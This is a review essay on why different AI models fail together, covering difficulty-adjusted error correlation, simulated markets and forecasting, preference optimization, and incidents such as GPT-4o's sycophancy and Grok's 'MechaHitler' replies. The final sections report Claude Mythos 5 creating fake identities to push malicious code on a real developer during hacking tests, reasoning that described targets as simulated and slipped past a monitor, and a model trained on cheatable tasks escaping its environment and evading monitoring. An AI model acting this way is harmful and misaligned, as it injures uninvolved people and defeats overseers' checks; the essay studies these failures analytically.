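An analyst who ignores difficulty sees that each model misses 30% of the questions, expects them to share 0.3 × 0.3 × 200 = 18 misses, and finds 31. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the link between joint errors and correlation as follows, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates:

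Chance that both err = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]

Here both error rates are 0.3 and the chance that both err is 31/200, or 0.155, so:

ρ = (0.155 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.31

An analyst who knows which questions are hard expects 26 shared misses, so only five are unexplained. The covariance that remains is zero on the easy questions and 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 on the hard ones, an average of 0.025. Dividing by the average variance within the two groups, 0.17, gives:

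ρ after adjusting for difficulty = 0.025 / 0.17 = 0.15

Allowing for difficulty has cut the correlation by half, although the models' answers are the same as before.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made this kind of adjustment to data from the same two leaderboards. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates the chance that model j gets item i right:

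Chance of a right answer = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues subtracted these predicted probabilities from the actual results and correlated the differences. The correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

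They conclude more broadly that excess agreement has no meaning until somebody defines what independence would look like. They prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of joint failure. If an analyst allows a separate hidden type of question for every possible combination of right and wrong answers, then knowing a question's type determines every model's result, and no correlation remains. At the other extreme, an analyst whose baseline accounts only for overall accuracy will find monoculture almost everywhere.

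The measured correlation also depends on which models are included, because the analyst usually has to infer how hard each question is from the models' own errors. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations between them almost disappeared. As they added models from other companies, the correlations between OpenAI's models returned. A question that every OpenAI model misses looks hard if the data include no other models, but if other companies' models get it right, the shared error looks like a weakness of OpenAI's models. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it exists.

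The same problem would arise with the hospital files. If every model on the market wrongly closed files that were missing a page, an analyst who inferred difficulty from the models' errors would classify those files as hard, even though a good clerk would find them easy. The adjusted correlation would then not reflect the shared flaw.

Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the HELM models were independent or too alike for the method to work. Among the Hugging Face models, they found groups that corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to which subjects the models were good at, and concluded that some monoculture was present.

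*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reports an even larger apparent effect of difficulty. Outside researchers have not reviewed this working paper, which comes from a small group and covers 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median agreement between models, adjusted for chance, was 0.498, while the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. Because these are different measures, the drop exaggerates the effect of the adjustment. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare. When Zinner gave ten models 1,500 new questions, a small dependence of 0.068 remained after the adjustment, and its range of uncertainty excluded zero.

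### Measuring difficulty some other way

Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring difficulty without the models under test. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli measured each question's difficulty by how much the 100 people who had answered it disagreed. The majority vote of nine models from seven families was right 72% of the time, 22 percentage points below what Kohli predicted for independent voters with the same error rates. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of that shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer difficulty scale. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

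Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the errors of the smaller models. Adjusting for difficulty left the average correlation between leading models almost unchanged on one dataset (from 0.465 to 0.467) and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

Neither result settles the dispute, because the questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models. Small models may also be a poor indicator of what is hard for large ones. On the first of Hossain and colleagues' datasets, the error correlation between a large model and a small one was only 0.07, so the adjustment could remove little.

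*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* examines why some pairs of models share more wrong answers than others. For each pair, it uses 36 other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match, which accounts for wrong answers that attract many models. It then uses a compression program to measure how much structure the pair's replies to unrelated requests share. On all ten sets of test questions, pairs whose replies differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers, even after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22, but difficulty that affects every model equally can't easily explain it.

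Difficulty probably explains much of the overlap that Kim and colleagues found, but the groups of related models on Hugging Face and the differences between pairs of models are good reasons to think it does not explain all of it.

### Why joint failures matter whatever their cause

This dispute may not matter to an institution that uses a second model as a check. In the worked example, both models miss the same 31 questions whether the analyst attributes the overlap to difficulty or to common training, and adjusting the correlation from 0.31 to 0.15 doesn't change that number.

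Chen points out that a system that chooses among its models' answers, for example by a vote, can't be right on a question that every model gets wrong. In Chen's larger test, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, so any such system could have scored at most 94.8%. Multiple-choice tests can hide this limit, because at least one model in a large group will usually pick the right option by luck. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without offering options, all the models in the test got the same 12.7% wrong. Most work in a hospital office resembles these open-ended questions.

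Correlation also only partly determines how often two models fail together. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims and found that correlation accounted for about half of the cases in which two models accepted the same false claim. The rest would have occurred even if the models' errors were independent, because each model was wrong fairly often.

The cause of a shared mistake matters when an institution chooses a remedy. If a file is hard for any reader, a human reviewer will probably get it wrong too, and the institution needs better information. A human reviewer may catch the mistake if the file is hard only for models trained in similar ways.

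The cause also matters when judging whether AI has made things worse, because the people a model replaces also find some of the same things difficult. In a rough comparison from Kohli's study, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, while the corresponding figure for people was 5.8. The comparison favours people because the majority human answer was treated as correct.

### Requests with no right answer

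Different models also give similar answers to easy requests that have many good answers, and difficulty can't explain that agreement. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to each of more than 70 models, 50 times per request. The average similarity in meaning between different models' answers was 71 to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advertisement for phone cases with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

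Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will always look somewhat alike. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% still passed the 0.8 similarity threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the sameness was real, but without human answers for comparison, nobody could say how unusual it was. Time was also one of the least varied of 12 topics, though a river still appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors about time from 15 newer models.

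*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer 95% of those for tools. In 28 categories, one answer took at least 80% of the total. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them. The models were not simply choosing common words, since their favourite answer was the one most common in general use in only 14 of the 96 categories.

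These results show that models from more than 20 developers have the same habits even when nothing requires them to. The results don't measure correlated failure, because answering "oak" is not a mistake. In three families of models whose developers published intermediate versions, the models moved furthest towards the common answers when the developers trained them on examples of good responses. Similar training methods may therefore give separately built models similar habits.

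Newer models have become more alike in some ways and less alike in others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed five model families from 2024 to 2026 using 25 measures of content and style. Different models became more similar in overall meaning, but they grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Repeated answers from a single model became more alike on 17 of 22 such measures, so random variation may do less to keep copies of one model from making the same mistakes.

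### Shared ignorance and shared objectives

Most of the evidence on wrong answers comes from exam questions, which test what a model knows or can work out. If two models give the wrong date for a treaty, both lack a fact that better training data could supply. The case-handling model might recognise that a page is missing and close the file anyway because training rewarded closures, and a model with that flaw could still rank first on a leaderboard.

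Two models could therefore make unrelated errors on exams and still share a flawed objective, if both developers rewarded their models for closing cases. They could also miss the same chemistry questions but treat incomplete files differently. A low error correlation on HELM would be weak evidence that an insurer's model would catch the mistakes of a hospital's model.

Standard tests also rarely include the unusual conditions that could trigger joint failures. When Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became 4.3 times as common. According to the paper, this result doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

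Hossain and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring a shared objective, because developers use models' judgements about which answer is better as a reward signal when they train new models. When GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all prefer the worse of two answers, developers who used any of the three as a judge would reward the same bad answer.

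## Experiments with groups of models in markets and forecasting

Market experiments let researchers measure how shared mistakes affect a whole group, because each purchase moves the price that every other trader faces, whereas a model's wrong answer on an exam doesn't affect any other model's score. Most of these experiments simulate the market, because researchers can then set an asset's true value and know exactly how wrong the price is. Several also fill the group with copies of one model, which most exam studies don't do.

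### Separating good reasons from shared habits

If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, every competent trader should buy it, and their agreement is no sign of a shared flaw. Ross, So and colleagues, in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, therefore split each model's trade into two parts. (One of them is Andrew Lo, who had studied the hedge fund losses of August 2007.)

Trade = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

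Here λ is the slope of the line that best fits that model's trades against the price gap. They call the part of a trade that follows the gap corrective, because it pushes the price towards the true value. The remainder is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. Suppose a model usually buys 1.5 shares for every dollar of gap. With a gap of $20 it would normally buy 30, so if it buys 22, the remainder is −8. If other models also buy less than usual in the same situations, their remainders are correlated.

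The researchers gave seven models 64 scenarios with different gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' views, and averaged five responses from each model to each scenario. Across the 21 pairs of models, the remainders were more strongly correlated when the two models were more capable, whether capability was measured by an exam or by users' votes. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over more models would have removed at most about half of the variance in the remainders.

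The p-values (0.001 or lower) overstate the evidence for the finding on capability, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent observations. Another possible explanation for the finding is that a weak model's trades contain more random variation, which lowers its correlation with every other model.

The finding on companies is weaker still because it rests on so few pairs of models from the same company. An appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so any seven of them include only three such pairs. Kim and colleagues, however, studied hundreds of models and found that those from the same company agreed more.

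### Copies of one model in a simulated market

Ross and colleagues then built a market for a single asset. In each run, the AI traders were all copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), and the remaining traders bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The AI traders saw a noisy estimate of this value. After each round, the price moved in proportion to purchases minus sales.

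Across five runs of each setting, the price stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced more of the random ones. With only AI traders, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet, which matches the order of how strongly each model reacted to the gap.

The next experiment added eight market comments to every trader's input in every round, with three runs per setting and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the Google model. When the comments were bland and pointed in different directions, the AI traders still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. When all eight comments claimed that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high, the error grew with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the error with random traders alone. Every order moved the price in the right direction with the bland comments, but with the misleading ones only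 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

Correlation helped when the copies' shared judgement was right and did harm when it was wrong. An observer could not have told the two markets apart just by seeing that the traders agreed.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from traders reading the same commentary, because no market gave traders different false commentary. If each trader had read separate commentary with the same slant, the price would probably have been just as wrong. The commentary also told traders to use the lower estimate, so it was closer to an instruction than to news.

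### The same mistake or different ones

*When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper from September, made the missing comparison outside finance. It tested eight routes, each a particular model served by a particular provider, on tasks such as arithmetic and data extraction. Each task contained an inserted mistake that the routes had to report and repair. In one condition all eight routes received the same mistake, and in the other each received a mistake drawn at random from the same pool.

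The average failure rate was nearly the same with separate mistakes (59.23%) as with a shared one (59.91%). But all eight routes failed on 117 of 1,677 tasks (6.98%) with a shared mistake, compared with 77 (4.59%) with separate mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning about difficult inputs explains how this can happen. Suppose half the mistakes in the pool are hard to spot. Each of the eight routes then gets a hard one half the time, whether they all receive the same mistake or each draws its own. All eight get a hard one together in half the tasks when they share a mistake, but in only one task in 256 on average when they draw separately.

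The study did not meet its criteria for confirmation. Zinner weighted the tasks differently from the plan and left out a preliminary check that the study would have failed. The two comparisons above also come from a later analysis, and the share of tasks on which at least half the routes failed fell slightly. The result is unconfirmed but worth following up, because a faulty national form gives every hospital the same mistake in this way.

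### Selling because the price has fallen

A crisis can also start without any false information. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave each of three models 108 market situations and recorded how often it sold. They then simulated a market in which hundreds of traders sold at those rates and other traders bought whenever the price was below the true value.

A wave of outside selling lowered the price by 9.2% on its own. The same wave lowered it by 17.3% when 400 traders were modelled on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which tends to sell after a large fall if it is already losing money. When the 400 traders were modelled on GPT-5.6 Luna instead, the price still fell by 9.2%, because Luna didn't trade on price changes alone.

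A market full of Luna traders could still crash. A fake headline about an investigation into the company caused a crash in every run with 400 traders, whichever of the three models they followed. Luna would have passed a test with falling prices despite this flaw, much as the Texas corn had passed Hooker's 1963 trial.

A simple rule that froze orders after a sharp fall, without using any model, kept the outside selling from doing extra damage. Prices in the simulated market were about as easy to move as the price of a thinly traded share, so the number of traders needed to cause a crash would be different in other markets.

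### Ten forecasters worth about 1.4

In a prediction market, traders buy shares in possible answers to a question, and the price of an answer serves as the group's estimate that it is right. Begin and colleagues filled such a market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong option. If traders have bought q₁ shares in one option and q₂ in the other, the rule for the price is:

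Price of option 1 = e^(q₁/100) / [e^(q₁/100) + e^(q₂/100)]

For example, when traders have bought 100 more shares in option 1 than in option 2, the price of option 1 is 0.73. Each copy bought an option only if its stated confidence in that option was higher than the price.

Over five trials of 50 questions, the market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The gap is within the margin of error, so ten copies seem to have done no better than one. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better either.

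Copies of a model made correlated errors even when they answered separately, without seeing a price that might have made them agree. The correlation averaged 0.68 across four model families, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral, compared with 0.40 between different families. At a correlation of 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Numerical estimates show the same pattern on a much larger scale. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions about quantities that people can only estimate. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model typically gave an error only 1.7% smaller than that of one copy. If each copy had been equally likely to guess too high or too low on every question, the reduction would have been 74 to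 79%. Three rounds of debate between the copies removed 93% of their disagreement but almost none of their shared error.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 113 real events from a 2025 forecasting tournament, all of which took place after the models' training data ended. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts. The best group of five forecasts included one from Grok 4, and removing Grok 4 worsened the group's score more than removing any other model, though it ranked only third on its own. The researchers chose and scored the best group on the same questions, so its advantage may be partly luck.

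### Preference optimization as a cause

Begin and colleagues also asked which stage of training makes copies err together. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use preference optimization, which works with pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better by a person or another model. In the version that Begin and colleagues studied, direct preference optimization (DPO), training increases this quantity for each pair:

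β × [log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse))]

P is the probability that the model now gives a particular answer, P₀ is the probability before this stage, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. Nothing in the formula rewards variety. If one kind of answer keeps winning, the model and all its copies can end up giving it nearly every time.

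Some developers publish a model's weights after each training stage, so Begin and colleagues could compare each model before and after DPO. Tülu 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the other model comes from researchers at Princeton.

| Model (billions of weights) | Error correlation before DPO | After DPO | Accuracy before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton (8) | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |
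| Tülu 3 (8) | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tülu 3 (70) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |

The two sets of weights in each row differ only by the DPO stage, so this is good evidence that DPO raised the correlation in these models. The correlation also depended on the setting that controls how randomly Llama chooses its words. When Begin and colleagues lowered that setting from 1.0 to 0.3, the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.85.

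It is easy to misread what rose. Copies that answer separately have only each question's chance of error, θ, in common, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula for joint failure gives:

ρ = variance of θ / [average θ × (1 − average θ)]

Suppose every copy guesses at random on each of 100 two-option questions. Then θ is always 0.5, so its variance and ρ are both zero. If training makes every copy always get the same 50 questions right and the other 50 wrong, the variance rises to 0.25 and ρ to 1, although each copy is still right half the time. ρ can therefore rise because copies answer more consistently, even if they make no more mistakes. The Princeton model was close to guessing before DPO, so Begin and colleagues rely mainly on Tülu 3. Fortuna and Bertalanič similarly warn that a noisier model has a lower ρ but is no more useful as a check.

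More reliable repetition is still a problem for the hospital and the insurer, because a second copy can catch the first copy's error only if it sometimes answers differently. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five models before and after all the training that follows text prediction. Wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common, and the model repeated 68.4% of these when it answered again.

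Researchers disagree about how much of this uniformity comes from preference optimization. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3 that were trained with the same methods on different data. One version lost 62% of its original semantic diversity during supervised fine-tuning and a further 4% during direct preference optimization (DPO). The other lost 38% and then 23% in the same stages.

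Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that Tülu 3's answers to open-ended requests were already much alike before DPO, and that DPO made them only slightly more so. Changing the prompt alone produced the same uniformity in a model trained only to predict text. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that both stages reduced variety in a third model, but that sets of ten answers with the same meaning arose mainly at DPO.

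These results are compatible with those of Begin and colleagues, since giving similarly worded answers to open requests is different from making the same errors on two-option questions. But the results make it unlikely that preference optimization is the only cause, and its effect seems to depend on the data.

Begin and colleagues measured the effect of DPO only between copies, so their experiment doesn't explain why models from different companies share errors. They also didn't train any model on flawed preferences. If preference training makes copies more uniform, a flaw in the preferences should appear more uniformly too, but that is an inference from their results.

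### What the simulations leave out

In most of these markets, every AI trader had the same instructions, whereas real firms write their own. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Instructions can also make agents behave more alike. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which AI agents followed their own private information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for finance professionals. When instructed to maximise profit, the agents began to follow the crowd in cases where that was profitable.

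These experiments also lacked human traders. Ross and colleagues used random traders instead, and Wang and Saxena used traders that followed a fixed rule. A person who doubted the commentary could have bought the underpriced asset and made money, as some traders presumably did in August 2007. But people might equally make the mispricing worse. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders usually kept prices closer to the true value than human subjects did, though the AI traders' results were also more alike. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) lists markets that mix human and AI traders as an open question.

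The simulated traders also had little time to adapt. A firm that lost money for weeks by trusting the same commentary would probably stop trusting it, but Ross and colleagues' simulated market ended after 100 rounds. But learning from one event may not help with the next. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini 3.5 Flash a false report that hackers had posted from a news agency's account in 2013. The model sold in 28% of cases and often identified the hoax. When they replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases.

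Evidence from live trading could settle some of these questions, but the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study that had applied standard measures of herding to live trading. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest, using daily recommendations on 24 large US shares from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. On days without a recent market fall, all three models recommended buying in 97% of the cases where all three gave a view on the same share. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, but models that nearly always recommend buying will be right and wrong together whatever their reasons.

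## Training and instruction errors that reached every user of a model

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the models, the tasks and often the mistakes. AI companies have also accidentally released faulty models or instructions to the public, and OpenAI and xAI have published explanations of three such cases. Outsiders have seen little of the data behind these explanations, but the companies had reason to find out what went wrong, and they describe it in some detail.

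### A reward for pleasing users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, and the result depends on the weight of each. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

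Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 7, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest:

Score of the honest answer = 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

Score of the flattering answer = 7(1 − w) + 9w = 7 + 2w

The flattering answer scores higher once w passes 0.2. Training can therefore start to favour flattery even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher and nobody at the company wanted the change.

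OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but none of them measured flattery. The company also tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just used as a reward in training. A model trained to earn good ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, so the trial was a poor way to check whether that reward was flawed.

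Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off". Nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable figures, released the update and later called that the wrong decision. The testers' judgement was probably OpenAI's most independent check, because they compared the model's behaviour with the company's written principles and did not rely on users' clicks.

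The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage data and complaints had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that every copy receives. This change removed much of the effect. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so full withdrawal came about five days after the release began.

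OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update would have affected fewer people than that, since not all of them would have used the new version in the few days it was available or asked for advice that invites flattery, but even 1% of them would be 5 million people.

### A habit that outlived its reward

OpenAI next described a harmless fault in which its models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Such words are easy to count, so the company could trace a reward error from one use of a model to others and then into later models.

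OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company looked into this in November 2025 and wasn't alarmed. After the launch of GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase, and OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in answers to people who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

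OpenAI had used a separate reward to train the playful Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. But the reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, so it didn't explain why goblins also appeared without that instruction.

During training, creature words also became more common in answers given without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had carried over to these answers, which is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds. The company also reuses some of its models' answers as examples for further training, so a model could pick up the habit from examples that mentioned goblins without receiving the Nerdy reward. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used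 to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention them.

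The explanation rests on the timing and on what OpenAI found in its data. The company reports no experiment in which it trained the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been stronger evidence. Still, the explanation fits the facts well, and it suggests that the case-handling model could have a similar problem. If a developer rewarded quick closures only in a mode meant for simple billing queries, the model could start closing medical complaints quickly too, and reused examples could pass the habit on to next year's model. The habit would be harder to find than the goblins because it would not show up in a word search.

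### An outdated instruction in Grok

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot. The company said this code was "independent of the underlying language model" and that the update had been active for 16 hours.

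The update had brought back old code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that an outdated instruction was mistakenly included in the system prompt and led the bot to mirror the tone and context of posts on X. Users' posts therefore triggered the behavior, and a copy with the same instruction would probably have replied normally to a post about gardening.

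xAI removed the old code and reworked the system around it, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. The fault was hard to miss because Grok replied in public, and Turkey blocked some of its content after it insulted President Erdoğan. If a similar instruction had reached an assistant that answers people privately, each user would have seen only their own conversation.

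xAI's explanation is a little too kind to the model. The instruction did this much damage only because Grok followed it as far as praising Hitler, and a model with firmer limits from its training might not have.

### How uniformly copies act on a shared fault

None of these accounts includes how often a copy with the fault acted on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has better evidence because it replayed an incident many times.

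In July 2026 AISI ran seven models through simulated hacking exercises. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

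Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten runs were among Mythos 5's 43, so about one copy in five misbehaved in this way. Those runs were not completely independent, because one copy left accounts and instructions online that later copies found and used. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that a mistake in the exercise's instructions had prohibited the intended solution. The mistake may have pushed some copies towards misconduct, but AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

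Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the worst run with a simulated internet, starting just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 clarifications, for example that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked every time, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

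The researchers then put eight models through 100 new simulated exercises. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of a similar attack in 60% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0 to 8%.

Copies of Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of the original runs, 60% of the new simulations and all the replays without the explicit ban. These differences make sense if a copy's behaviour depends heavily on the situation it is in. In the original exercise, each copy took its own route, and many never reached a point where an attack on a stranger looked useful. In the replays, every copy started with the same history from a run that had already gone wrong, and random variation between copies gave almost no protection.

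The protection a second or third copy would give depends on how the risk varies across exercises, as well as on the 60% figure. By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, three copies would all misbehave in about 22% of exercises if every exercise carried the same risk, but in 60% if some exercises always triggered misconduct and the rest never did.

Such behaviour seems to be very rare in ordinary use. After earlier incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents already known and nothing else as serious. In all four, Claude was working on exercises from the same outside partner and had been told it had no internet access when it did. This pattern fits a flaw that appears only under particular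 conditions, which can look negligible when counted over millions of uses.

One weakness of the review is that it used Claude to check Claude. Järviniemi and colleagues note that another of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of these incidents, because the model's reasoning described its targets as simulated, which made the harmful steps look justified.

Newer Anthropic models did much better in AISI's simulations. Mythos 5.1 attempted the final step in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did. But these models also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well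 because they recognised the test.

Training may not account for the whole improvement. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor. Both sets of tests showed progress, but their measurements of the remaining misconduct differ enormously. Newer models were not always better. GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although its output in 89% of runs described the results it was given as fabricated.

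### Flawed tasks in training

Anthropic suspects that its training tasks are part of the cause. Some could be solved by cheating, or could not be solved honestly, so a model could earn rewards by getting round the rules. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and repeatedly tried to evade monitoring. Before this training, the same model did not go nearly as far.

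The comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to do harm in other settings. It doesn't show that the same thing happened to Mythos 5, whose training had much less cheating. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause.

Anthropic had caught some problems of this kind before release. In February 2026 it noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the tasks, and it threw away three days of training. This was a smaller setback than having to correct a model that customers already use. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. Some faulty tasks stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

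### Central correction

The cases differ in what the copies shared and in how much one correction achieved.

| Case | What the copies shared | Who noticed | Time to correction | Was one central fix enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Weights shaped by a faulty mix of rewards | Users and OpenAI staff | 3 days to new instructions, about 5 to full withdrawal | Yes, for new conversations |
| Goblins | A reward, then reused training examples | Users and OpenAI staff | About 4 months from the first check to retiring the Nerdy style | No, the habit returned in GPT-5.5 |
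| Grok | An instruction | Anyone reading its replies on X | 16 hours | Yes, according to xAI |
| Mythos 5 | Probably a tendency from training | AISI's security team | About an hour to stop the runs | No, stopping the runs did not change the model |

The GPT-4o and Grok incidents best support the view that central control makes a shared model safer. OpenAI took less than a week to correct the behaviour of a product with 500 million weekly users. If 500 hospitals had each built their own model and several had learned to flatter patients, someone would have had to find and correct each faulty model separately. Few hospitals could afford expert testers, and few would publish their mistakes for others to learn from.

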